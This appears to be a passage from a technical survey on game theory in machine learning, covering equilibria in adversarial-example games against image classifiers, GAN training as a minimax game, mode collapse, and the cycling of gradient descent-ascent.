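Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found a pure equilibrium by restricting what the defender can do. In their game, a trained classifier that sorts images into two classes stays fixed. The attacker and the defender simultaneously add a change to each image, each of length at most ε. The attacker can choose a different change for each image, but the defender doesn't know the correct labels, so it must use the same change v for every image or draw v from a fixed distribution. The attacker wins on an image if the classifier's label flips.

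They assume that the boundary between the classes is flat within 2ε of each image. The attacker's best move is then to push the image straight towards the boundary with full strength. This push is best against every defence because, with a flat boundary, the defender's v only adds a constant to the score. The defender's best reply is the v that keeps the largest share of images safe from this push. If that share is φ, the attacker's average payoff is 1 − 2φ, on a scale from −1 to 1.

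Here the attacker would attack the same way whether or not it saw the defence. This holds because the boundary is flat and the classifier is fixed, and it does not help an engineer who is still choosing the network's weights. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the defence raised the approximate accuracy under this attack from 53.3% to 71.2% on average. With the same defence, accuracy under PGD was higher, at 94.0%.

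### Randomised classifiers

When the defender can choose the classifier, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a game with two classes in which the attacker can move each data point by a limited distance. They proved that no pure equilibrium exists if the attacker is penalised even slightly for moving points. Without a penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary and the defender can do nothing about it.

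An attacker who is penalized for changes moves only the points that it can get across the boundary. It moves all the positive examples out of the strip just inside the positive side, so the remaining points there are negative. The classifier's best reply is to label the strip negative. This moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier can be optimal against every attack. A deterministic classifier may still have the best worst-case performance, but it will not be a best reply to the attack chosen in response to it.

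They also show how to improve on any single classifier h₁. Let h₂ be the best reply to the best attack on h₁. If the defender uses h₁ with a high enough probability below 1 and h₂ otherwise, its worst-case loss is strictly lower than with h₁ alone. The attacker can aim at either classifier, but many of its attacks work only some of the time. In one of their small examples, an attacker fools the original classifier on 8 points, an adversarially trained one on 7, and an even mixture on an average of 6.5.

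Their paper left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proved for a closely related game that approximate equilibria exist, and that an exact one exists if some randomised classifier attains the lowest possible worst-case risk. The lowest risk that a randomised classifier can guarantee equals the highest risk that an attacker can force without knowing the classifier, so, as in von Neumann's theorem, a player with the right mixed strategy does no worse by announcing it.

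The attacker may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, a condition that is hard to meet in a deployed system. If an attack works on half of the draws and the attacker can submit the same image ten times, with a new draw each time, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.9%.

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. It used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. The mixture had an accuracy of 55% under a version of PGD that took the mixture into account, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

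This advantage did not last. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that PGD is a poor test of such mixtures, which were more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks under a better attack. The theorem about mixtures still holds, but it requires exact best replies, which training only approximates. Meanwhile, single networks have improved with larger sizes and more training data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, whereas the best networks classified nearly all unaltered images correctly.

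## Generative adversarial networks as a game, 2014 to 2020

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to imitate real data and a second learns to detect the imitations. Engineers usually keep the imitator and discard its opponent, whereas in the games between classifiers and attackers they wanted a good classifier and the attacker was a threat to it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and proved that the imitation is perfect at the equilibrium of an idealised game in which both players may choose any function. Networks can't represent every function, and a game between them may have no equilibrium.

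### The generator, the discriminator and the objective

The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into data such as an image, G(z). Since z is random, the generator defines a probability distribution over images. The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on the same objective:

V(G, D) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))].

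The first average is over real images x and the second is over z. The generator influences only the second average. The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. V is never positive, and it reaches zero only if the discriminator gives every real image a 1 and every generated image a 0.

Suppose the discriminator can be any function, and fix the generator. Let p(x) be the probability of image x in the real data and g(x) its probability under the generator. Then

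V = Σ [p(x) ln D(x) + g(x) ln(1 − D(x))],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. Each image has its own term, so the discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each one. Setting the derivative p(x)/D(x) − g(x)/(1 − D(x)) to zero gives the best reply:

D∗(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)).

This is the true probability that x is real if a fair coin decides whether to show a real or a generated image.

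Putting D∗ back into the objective gives the generator's worst case:

max_D V(G, D) = −ln 4 + 2 · JSD(p, g).

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With m = (p + g)/2, it equals ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ g ln(g/m). It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Against an optimal discriminator, the generator therefore does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly, which gives V = −ln 4, about −1.386.

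### Checking both players' inequalities

The calculation so far solves a leader-follower problem, in which the discriminator is optimized after the generator is fixed. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no change to the generator can improve its payoff while the discriminator stays fixed.

If g = p, the best-reply discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and by definition no other discriminator does better. If the discriminator stays at 1/2, both logarithms equal ln(1/2) whatever the images look like, so V is −ln 4 for every generator. The generator therefore can't lower V, so both inequalities hold.

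At equilibrium, the generator is indifferent between its strategies, much like the filter in the spam game. Against the equilibrium discriminator, a generator of pure noise would do as well as a perfect one. But the noise generator and this discriminator would not be in equilibrium, because the discriminator could gain by changing its strategy.

The discriminator's output also matters for images that are not in the data and that the generator never produces. Raising it to 0.9 for such an image leaves V unchanged, but the generator could then gain by producing that image. So in equilibrium the discriminator must output 1/2 on images that occur in the data and at most 1/2 on all others.

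Barnett works out what happens if the discriminator commits first. If M is its highest output, the generator's best reply is to produce only an image that gets M, which gives V = E[ln D(x)] + ln(1 − M). This is at most ln M + ln(1 − M), and so at most −ln 4. The discriminator can secure −ln 4 by always outputting 1/2, so the value is the same in either order. However, the generator has to match the data only if it commits first, because every generator is a best reply to a discriminator that always outputs 1/2.

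### A two-point example and the collapse of the generator

Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B. A makes up 80% of the real data, and the generator produces each image half the time.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| **Real data, p** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Generator, g** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Best-reply discriminator, D∗** | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| **ln(1 − D∗)** | −0.956 | −0.336 |

The objective is

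0.8 ln 0.615 + 0.2 ln 0.286 + 0.5 ln 0.385 + 0.5 ln 0.714 ≈ −1.285,

compared with −1.386 at equilibrium. Image A gets the higher output, so the generator gains by producing it more often. If it moves to (0.6, 0.4) and the discriminator replies again, the objective falls to −1.338. If it moves all the way to (0.8, 0.2), the objective reaches −1.386 and neither player can improve.

A generator that plays its full best reply to the fixed discriminator overshoots. With D fixed, V is linear in the generator's probabilities, and each unit of probability contributes −0.956 on A but only −0.336 on B, so the generator produces A every time, which lowers V to −1.594. This is below the value of the game because the uneven discriminator is not an equilibrium strategy. The duality gap of the original pair is −1.285 − (−1.594), or about 0.31.

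If the discriminator then plays its best response, it outputs 4/9 on A and 1 on B, since every B is now real. The generator's best response is to produce only B. After the discriminator responds again, the generator returns to producing only A, so it keeps alternating and never learns to produce both.

The same happens with any finite set of images. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) proves that a generator's best replies to a fixed discriminator are the distributions that use only images with the highest discriminator output. If a single image has the highest output, the generator collapses onto it. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Researchers now call it mode collapse, where a mode is a region in which the data are concentrated.

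Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one or more small steps of the discriminator with one small step of the generator. They proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its best reply before every generator step and the steps are small enough. The proof relies on the worst case, max_D V, being convex in the generator's probabilities. But training changes a network's weights, and they acknowledged that the worst case is generally not convex in those.

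Collapse can happen even if the generator can produce the right distribution. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, in which the real data are three equally likely points on a circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°. The generator chooses three points. The discriminator places three narrow bumps, and its output is high near them. If all the generated points start at 0°, the discriminator's best reply is to put its bumps near 120° and 240°. One of these two places gets at least two of the three bumps, so the generator moves all its points there. This cycle repeats forever, although the game has an equilibrium in which both players spread out evenly over the data points.

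### The non-saturating loss

Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the generator's poor images, and the generator's term ln(1 − D(G(z))) becomes nearly flat. If the discriminator converts a score into a probability D with the logistic function, the slope of ln(1 − D) with respect to the score is −D. When D is 0.01, the slope is only −0.01, so the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve.

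Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise E[ln D(G(z))] instead. The slope of ln D with respect to the score is 1 − D, which is 0.99 for the same image and so 99 times as large. This is the non-saturating loss. The discriminator's objective stays the same, so the two losses to minimise are

L_D = −E[ln D(x)] − E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))] and

L_G = −E[ln D(G(z))].

These losses do not sum to a constant, so a single minimax objective no longer describes training. We need the general definition of Nash equilibrium, which has a separate inequality for each player's loss. Franci and Grammatico (2020) write the GAN problem in this general form in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks via stochastic Nash games*. Their guarantee that an equilibrium exists requires each player's loss to be convex in that player's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks.

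The ideal equilibrium is the same under the non-saturating loss as under the original. Against any fixed discriminator, an unrestricted generator does best under either loss by producing the images with the highest discriminator output, so its best replies are the same. A restricted generator's best replies can differ between the two losses. Suppose one setting of its weights produces images that all get 0.5, while another produces images that get 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time. The average of ln(1 − D) is −0.693 for the first setting and −1.204 for the second, and the generator minimises this average under the original loss, so the second setting is better. The averages of ln D are also −0.693 and −1.204, but the generator maximises this average under the non-saturating loss, so the first setting is better.

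Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues (2017) worked out in *GANGs* when a game with separate losses is still equivalent to a zero-sum game. The term for real images depends only on the discriminator, so adding it to the generator's payoff does not change the equilibria. The game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum one if the two players' terms for generated images sum to zero. The non-saturating loss breaks this condition, but the condition holds again if the discriminator maximises E[ln D(x)] − E[ln D(G(z))].

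That repair creates a different game from the one most engineers train. The discriminator's payoff from image x is now (p(x) − g(x)) ln D(x). Its best reply is to output 1 wherever real images are more common and the lowest allowed value wherever generated images are more common. In the two-point example, it would output 1 on A instead of 0.615.

The Wasserstein GAN, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a single objective and addresses the lack of signal differently. If generated and real images never coincide, an ideal original discriminator separates them perfectly and V is 0, however close the two sets are. The Wasserstein discriminator returns a score f(x) whose slope may not exceed 1, and it maximises E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]. The maximum equals the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If all real data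 are at 0 and all generated data are at t, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2 for every t other than 0, while this distance is |t|, which shrinks as the generated data move closer to the real data.

### What a mixture over parameters means

For networks with bounded parameters and continuous payoffs, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over parameter vectors. A mixed generator produces each image by drawing one network from the distribution and feeding it random numbers. The resulting distribution of images is the weighted average of the networks' distributions.

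Mixing discriminators differs from averaging their outputs because the logarithm is not linear. If two equally likely discriminators give a real image 0.9 and 0.1, the average payoff from that image is −1.204. A single discriminator that outputs their average, 0.5, gets −0.693. Averaging the outputs does at least as well as mixing against any generator, so a discriminator needs to mix only if its network can't represent the average.

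A smaller version of the circle game from Arora and colleagues shows why the generator may need a mixed strategy. The generator chooses one point and the discriminator chooses one bump of height 1. The discriminator's payoff is its average output on the data minus its output on the generated point. If the generator commits to a point, the discriminator can put its bump on a data point at least 120° away and get a payoff of about 1/3. If the discriminator commits to a bump, the generator can move onto it and lower the payoff to about −2/3 or less, so there is no pure equilibrium. If both instead choose each data point with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is 0 and neither can gain by changing strategy.

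### Approximate equilibria from finite mixtures

A mixed equilibrium may require infinitely many networks. Arora and colleagues proved that a finite number is enough for an approximate equilibrium. They replace the logarithm in the objective by a general function φ, so that the discriminator maximises E[φ(D(x))] + E[φ(1 − D(G(z)))]. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The function φ is concave, changes at a limited rate and stays between −Δ and Δ. The plain logarithm is unbounded, so engineers would have to use a version that is cut off near zero.
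- The networks' parameters are bounded, and their outputs change at a limited rate as the parameters or inputs change.
- For every possible image, some setting of the generator's parameters produces almost exactly that image every time.

For a discriminator with n parameters, there are then

T = C · Δ² · n · log(Kn/ε) / ε²

generators whose equal mixture, together with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, is an ε-approximate equilibrium. C is a fixed constant and K combines the limits on the rates of change. The proof has three steps:

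1. By always outputting 1/2, the discriminator secures 2φ(1/2) against every generator.
2. An infinite mixture can hold it to that amount. Draw a real image at random and use a generator that produces almost exactly this image. The discriminator's output can't change quickly, so it can't separate the results from real data. Since φ is concave, it then earns at most about 2φ(1/2).
3. Draw T generators at random from an optimal mixture. For any one discriminator, the average payoff over the sample is probably close to that over the whole mixture. A finite set of discriminators represents all the others closely enough, and with T this large the sample is probably good against the whole set at once.

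T grows with the number of discriminator parameters, so the mixture can be very large. With a million parameters, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million generators before multiplying by C and the logarithm.

The equilibrium also guarantees less than the ideal one. Each generator in the mixture could reproduce a single training image, so that the mixture only memorises T images. More generally, Arora and colleagues showed that a discriminator with n parameters can't distinguish the full data distribution from a random sample of roughly n/ε² images, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhao (2026) makes a related point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that generated data can pass the test because the class of discriminators is too weak. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient training finds the mixture.

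Arora and colleagues also combined the mixture into one larger generator, which makes the approximate equilibrium pure. This network runs all T generators on the same random input and uses one extra random number to choose which output to keep. It switches off the others by adding a large negative number before their final activation function, which turns negative values into zero. The network has one more layer than the originals, but its parameter count grows roughly with the square of n.

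The experiments used mixtures of only five generators and five discriminators, far too few for the theorem to apply. The Inception score, used to compare models on the CIFAR-10 photographs, is higher when a separate classifier recognises the images confidently and finds many different classes among them. With DCGAN, a common design for image networks, the mixture scored 7.72, the best single pair of ordinary size scored 7.16, and real photographs scored 11.24. A single DCGAN pair with about five times as many parameters reached only 7.34, so the extra capacity doesn't explain the whole gain. Some other designs scored higher without mixing, up to 8.59.

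### Finite network games

Oliehoek and colleagues treated the GAN as a finite zero-sum game, which it is on any real computer. A mixed equilibrium then exists without any assumption about what the generator can produce.

Treating the game as finite also keeps players from getting stuck at local optima. There may be no small change to a network's weights that improves it, even when very different weights would be much better. With mixed strategies, a player can always shift a little probability to the better network, which raises the player's expected payoff because that payoff is linear in the probabilities. If neither player can gain from a small shift of probability, their strategies therefore form a full Nash equilibrium. Finding the better network is still difficult.

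The 2018 version of their work accepts that training finds only imperfect replies. It defines a resource-bounded equilibrium as a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve by running its training procedure once more. If that procedure always comes within ε of a best reply, the pair is an ε-approximate equilibrium. They search for such a pair with a method called Parallel Nash Memory:

1. Start with one generator and one discriminator.
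2. Train a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators, and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators.
3. Stop if the newcomers' payoffs against these mixtures add up to zero or less.
4. Otherwise, measure each newcomer against every stored opponent and add the results to a payoff table. Solve the table exactly, use its equilibrium as the new pair of mixtures, and return to step 2.

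The method keeps every old network, so a discriminator that recognises an abandoned type of fake is still available if the generator produces that type again. With deterministic training the process must end, because there are only finitely many networks to add. Training from random starting weights can miss an improvement by chance, so the experiments used a fixed number of rounds instead.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested the method on points in the plane that formed 9 or 16 clusters, because they could check directly which clusters a generator had missed. The mixtures produced points in every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some. On one task with nine randomly placed clusters, the mixture had 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN. The mixture's discriminator was nearly flat around the data, with outputs close to 0.5, as expected at the ideal equilibrium.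 The mixture did not cover each cluster fully, because a generator's best reply still tends towards a single point. Training the generator more slowly covered more of each cluster but also produced some points outside the clusters.

They then trained new generators and discriminators to attack the finished pairs. Adding the two attackers' payoffs gives an estimate of the duality gap, because the unknown value of the game cancels out. The gap was close to zero for the mixtures, even when larger networks attacked them, while even weak attackers could exploit the ordinary GAN. Larger ordinary GANs were not reliably harder to exploit.

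These numbers can understate the true gap because the attackers were not exact best replies. The discriminators in the mixtures also trained on extra fake points scattered around the data, which the standard GAN method does not include. The experiments therefore don't isolate the effect of mixing, and they provide little evidence about images.

### Games with no Nash equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that some GAN games have no pure equilibrium. In their examples, the data follow a normal distribution and the generator is linear, with a limit on how far it can stretch its input. Engineers often impose similar limits on real generators to make training more stable.

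In the one-dimensional case with the original objective, let the real data be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal, u is any number and |w| is at most 1, so its output is always less spread out than the real data. Suppose some w, u and discriminator D form an equilibrium.

1. D must be the best reply p/(p + g). Writing r(x) for p(x)/g(x), we get ln(1 − D(x)) = −ln(1 + r(x)), so the generator gains by moving its output to where ln(1 + r(x)) is larger on average.
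2. For two normal distributions, r(x) = (|w|/2) · exp((x − u)²/(2w²) − x²/8). The coefficient of x² in the exponent is 1/(2w²) − 1/8, which is positive because |w| is at most 1. The exponent is therefore strictly convex in x, and so is ln(1 + r(x)).
3. Hold D fixed and shift all of the generator's output by t. The generator's average gain is a strictly convex function of t, and such a function has no maximum, not even a local one. Some small shift therefore helps the generator.

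This contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium. (If w is 0, the generator always outputs one number. The discriminator can reject exactly that number, and any shift escapes it.)

The generator closest to the data has w = 1 and u = 0, and V is about −1.20 when the discriminator plays its best reply. That discriminator outputs 1/3 at the centre, where the generator produces too much, and 0.995 at x = 4, where real data are far more common than generated data. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower V to about −2.24 by shifting its output by 2. But once the discriminator replies to the shift, the generator is worse off than it was before the shift. So w = 1 and u = 0 solve the leader-follower problem but are not part of a Nash equilibrium.

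Farnia and Ozdaglar proved similar results for the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN and for a version with squared distances. If the discriminator in that version is quadratic, the game doesn't even have a local Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by making a small change alone.

*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* proves that a GAN on a finite set of images has an equilibrium if the distributions available to the generator form a convex, compact set, even if the real distribution is not among them. In the two-point example, suppose the generator can produce A with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.6, the discriminator's best reply is to output 0.571 on A and 0.333 on B. This is an equilibrium because the generator would gain only by producing more of A, which it cannot do.

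The linear generator's distributions do not form a convex set, since an equal mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal. Choosing the network at random can produce such mixtures. With w = 1, each network's output has variance 1, which is too narrow for data with variance 4. If we keep w = 1 and draw u from a normal distribution with variance 3, the combined output has variance 1 + 3 = 4 and matches the data exactly. Together with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, this mixture of networks is an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

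Farnia and Ozdaglar also show that if some generator reproduces the data distribution, it forms an equilibrium with a constant discriminator, in both the original game and the Wasserstein versions. They point out that this is of little use if the data are a finite training set, because a generator that reproduces the set exactly has only memorised it. The Wasserstein games can also have an equilibrium when no generator matches the data, as in a case where the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

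### Experiments with a frozen discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether ordinary training reaches a Nash equilibrium by training three common types of GAN on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. If training had reached a Nash equilibrium, this could not have lowered the generator's objective. In all six experiments, the objective fell quickly from the start, and the images got worse.

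The fall in the objective shows that the trained pairs were not even local equilibria. The loss of image quality is weaker evidence, because a generator that is indifferent at an equilibrium could also produce worse images without violating either equilibrium inequality. The experiments also don't rule out an equilibrium in these games, since training may have missed one.

Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker concept, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust a little before anyone scores the generator's change. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game with objective

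V_λ(G, D) = max_D′ [V(G, D′) − (λ/2) · ‖D′ − D‖²],

where ‖D′ − D‖ measures how far the discriminator moves and λ sets the price of moving. As λ grows without limit, the discriminator can't move and we get back the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 it replies freely, and the generator faces the leader-follower problem. For Wasserstein games, they proved that the generator closest to the data belongs to a proximal equilibrium for a suitable λ, under conditions that include convexity of a set built from the best-reply discriminators.

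They repeated the six experiments with λ = 0.1, letting the discriminator adjust for 50 steps each time. The objective and the images now changed little in five of them. In the sixth, a Wasserstein GAN trained on faces, the objective still fell, but only about a third as far as before. Training on the proximal objective from the start also raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10, for example from 4.16 to 4.56 for one of the smaller Wasserstein GANs, but it required 20 extra discriminator optimisation steps in every round.

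## Where gradient training stops, 2016 to 2026

When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminators of trained GANs, the generators could still improve their objectives, so training had not reached even a local Nash equilibrium. One possible reason is that some GAN games have no equilibrium. But gradient training can also fail to reach an equilibrium that exists, even when each player controls only one number. For games with many parameters, complexity theorists proved in 2026 that no gradient-based method can be efficient for every objective.

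### The game V(x, y) = xy

In gradient descent-ascent, one player repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of a shared objective and the other takes a small step up. Goodfellow set a simple case as an exercise, in which the minimiser controls x, the maximiser controls y, and the objective is V(x, y) = xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can change V alone. If y were positive, the minimiser could lower V without limit by lowering x, and any other non-zero value of x or y gives one of the players a similar opportunity.

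The spam game with one trainable parameter per player has the same form, because

C(p, q) = 32/55 + 1.1(p − 4/11)(q − 6/11).

The game is also a tiny Wasserstein GAN. Suppose all real data are at 0, the generator puts all its output at x, and the discriminator gives a point s the score −ys. The score of the real data minus that of the generated data is then xy.

If the players move continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer to it. Starting from (1, 0), the maximiser raises y because x is positive. Once y is positive, the minimiser lowers x, and when x falls below zero, the maximiser starts lowering y.

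Real training moves in steps, which makes things worse by carrying the players farther from the equilibrium. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. This move is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras' theorem it multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. Smaller steps only slow the growth. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by 5% over the 1,000 steps needed to replace those 100.

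When training circles an equilibrium, the average position over a full cycle is the equilibrium itself, much as averaged strategies converge in repeated play. But averaging a neural network's weights over a cycle can produce a bad network, so engineers need the current weights to converge.

### Extragradient steps and penalties

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, uses a trial step to fix the problem. The players take the trial step, measure the slopes there, and then use those slopes to move from their original point. One of Brückner and colleagues' algorithms for spam filters uses a similar trial step.

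From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, an ordinary simultaneous step leads to (1, 0.1), which is further from the equilibrium. The real step also starts from (1, 0) but uses the slopes at (1, 0.1). The minimiser's slope there is 0.1 instead of 0, so the real step also lowers x and ends at (0.99, 0.1), which is closer to the equilibrium than (1, 0). In general, the method multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any step size below 1. It needs two slope measurements per step.

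Another remedy is to penalise the discriminator for a steep slope. In the tiny GAN, the slope's size is |y|, so the objective becomes xy − (γ/2)y² for some γ > 0. The equilibrium stays at the origin, but the penalty pulls y towards zero and damps the rotation. With simultaneous steps, the players spiral inwards if γ is larger than η.

| Method, with η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0) | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
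|---|---|
| **Simultaneous steps** | 1.64 |
| **Alternating steps** | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| **Extragradient** | 0.61 |
| **Simultaneous steps with a penalty, γ = 0.2** | 0.63 |

In the alternating version, the maximiser reacts to the minimiser's new position instead of its old one. This stops the outward spiral, but the players still circle.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues built R3GAN, a simplified image GAN that penalises the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images. They proved that training converges locally, meaning from any starting point close enough to the solution, but the proof does not establish whether training from random weights will get that close. R3GAN produced better images than the widely used StyleGAN2 on several standard datasets.

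### Cycling in finite games

Cycling also occurs in games other than the xy game. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty h. The penalty stops the player from jumping to a single action. Different penalties give different rules. For example, Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ gives a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights.

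They proved that these rules do not converge in any finite zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In continuous time, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

We can see this in the spam game. If both sides use multiplicative weights in continuous time, the quantity

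−(4/11) ln p − (7/11) ln(1 − p) − (6/11) ln q − (5/11) ln(1 − q)

never changes. It is at its lowest only at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else can't get there. If both start with even odds, the filter's probability of inspecting words swings between about 23% and 51% forever.

The general proof follows the differences between the running totals of a player's actions. Their rate of change depends on the opponent's strategy but not on the player's own, so a region of starting points keeps its volume during play and can't shrink to a point. A conserved quantity like the one above keeps the differences bounded. In 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies in space, Henri Poincaré showed that a bounded system that preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started.

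If no equilibrium uses every action, the probabilities of the actions that appear in no equilibrium fall toward zero, and the players generally keep cycling among the rest. Play can settle at a point only if the game has only one equilibrium and it is pure.

Under the same rules in continuous time, a player's average regret after time t is at most (max h − min h)/t, whatever the opponent does. This bound shrinks faster than the 1/√t that players can guarantee when they move in rounds. Low regret is therefore not evidence that the current strategies are converging. The theorem covers mixed strategies in finite games and does not apply directly to neural network weights, so for those we have to rely on measurements.

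### Three local solution concepts

For neural networks, it is usually impossible to check whether a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because even when the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore use weaker concepts that depend only on what happens near a point. In the three concepts below, x minimises f and y maximises it.

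A point (x∗, y∗) is a local Nash equilibrium if, for some δ > 0,

f(x∗, y) ≤ f(x∗, y∗) ≤ f(x, y∗)

for all x and y within δ of x∗ and y∗.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argued that this is the wrong concept for most machine learning, because the standard formulations of GANs and adversarial training are sequential, or leader-follower, games. They defined a local minimax point, in which the maximiser may reply to the minimiser's change:

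f(x∗, y) ≤ f(x∗, y∗) ≤ max f(x, y′), with the maximum over all y′ within h(δ) of y∗.

This must hold for every sufficiently small δ, all x within δ of x∗ and all y within δ of y∗. The function h sets how far the maximiser may move in reply, and h(δ) must shrink to zero as δ does.

A first-order equilibrium considers only slopes. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, give the approximate version, in which

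∇ₓf(x∗, y∗) · (x − x∗) ≥ −ε and ∇ᵧf(x∗, y∗) · (y − y∗) ≤ ε

for every allowed x and y. With ε = 0 and no constraints, this just means that both gradients are zero. The condition is very weak. For f = −x² + y², the origin is a first-order equilibrium although each player is at the worst point it could choose.

Suppose one player chooses x to minimise f = −3x² + 4xy − y² and the other chooses y to maximise it. This game has a solution when the minimiser moves first, but it has no Nash equilibrium, not even a local one. Both partial derivatives are zero only at the origin, so no other point can be an equilibrium. The origin is not one either, because with y fixed at 0, f = −3x², and the minimiser can lower f by moving x away from 0. Moving to x = 0.1, for example, lowers f from 0 to −0.03. But if the maximiser can respond, the best reply to x = 0.1 is y = 0.2, which raises f to 0.01. The best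 reply to any x is y = 2x, which gives f = x². A minimiser who expects this reply should therefore choose x = 0, so the origin solves the sequential problem.

The curvatures give the same answer. With y fixed, the curvature of f in x is −6, but a local Nash equilibrium requires it to be at least zero. Jin and colleagues' test for a local minimax point corrects this curvature for the maximiser's reply. With subscripts for second derivatives, the corrected curvature is

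fₓₓ − fₓᵧ²/fᵧᵧ = −6 + 16/2 = 2,

which is positive, as the test requires. The test also requires the curvature in y to be negative, and here it is −2.

| Concept | What it rules out | Does the origin of f qualify? | Does one always exist on bounded, convex action sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local Nash equilibrium** | A gain from a small change while the opponent stays still | No | No |
| **Local minimax point** | A gain for the minimiser that survives a small reply, or a gain for the maximiser from a small change | Yes | No |
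| **First-order equilibrium** | A slope that offers a feasible improvement | Yes | Yes, if f is smooth |

First-order equilibria always exist for the same reason that Nash equilibria do. One step of gradient descent-ascent, followed by projection onto the allowed sets, is a continuous map from a bounded convex set into itself. Brouwer's theorem implies that this map leaves some point unchanged, and that point is a first-order equilibrium.

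Jin and colleagues point out that the function sin(x + y) has no local Nash equilibrium. Its curvature in x always equals its curvature in y, so wherever both slopes are zero, the function is at a peak in both directions or a valley in both, and one player can do better by moving.

### How fast the maximiser moves

Gradient descent-ascent ignores the order of moves, since each player treats the other as fixed when it computes its slope. It can still find sequential solutions if the maximiser moves faster. Suppose the maximiser's steps are γ times as large as the minimiser's. With very small steps, the paths for f = −3x² + 4xy − y² follow

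dx/dt = (6x − 4y)/γ and dy/dt = 4x − 2y.

The origin attracts nearby points exactly when 6/γ − 2 is negative, that is, when γ > 3. At equal speeds (γ = 1), the minimiser moves away from the origin before the maximiser can make the move unprofitable. At γ = 4, the maximiser responds quickly enough to prevent this, and the pair spirals in to the origin.

Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, as γ grows without limit, the points that attract gradient descent-ascent are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases in which the objective has no curvature in some direction of y. For a fixed γ, training can miss some strict local minimax points and settle at points of other kinds.

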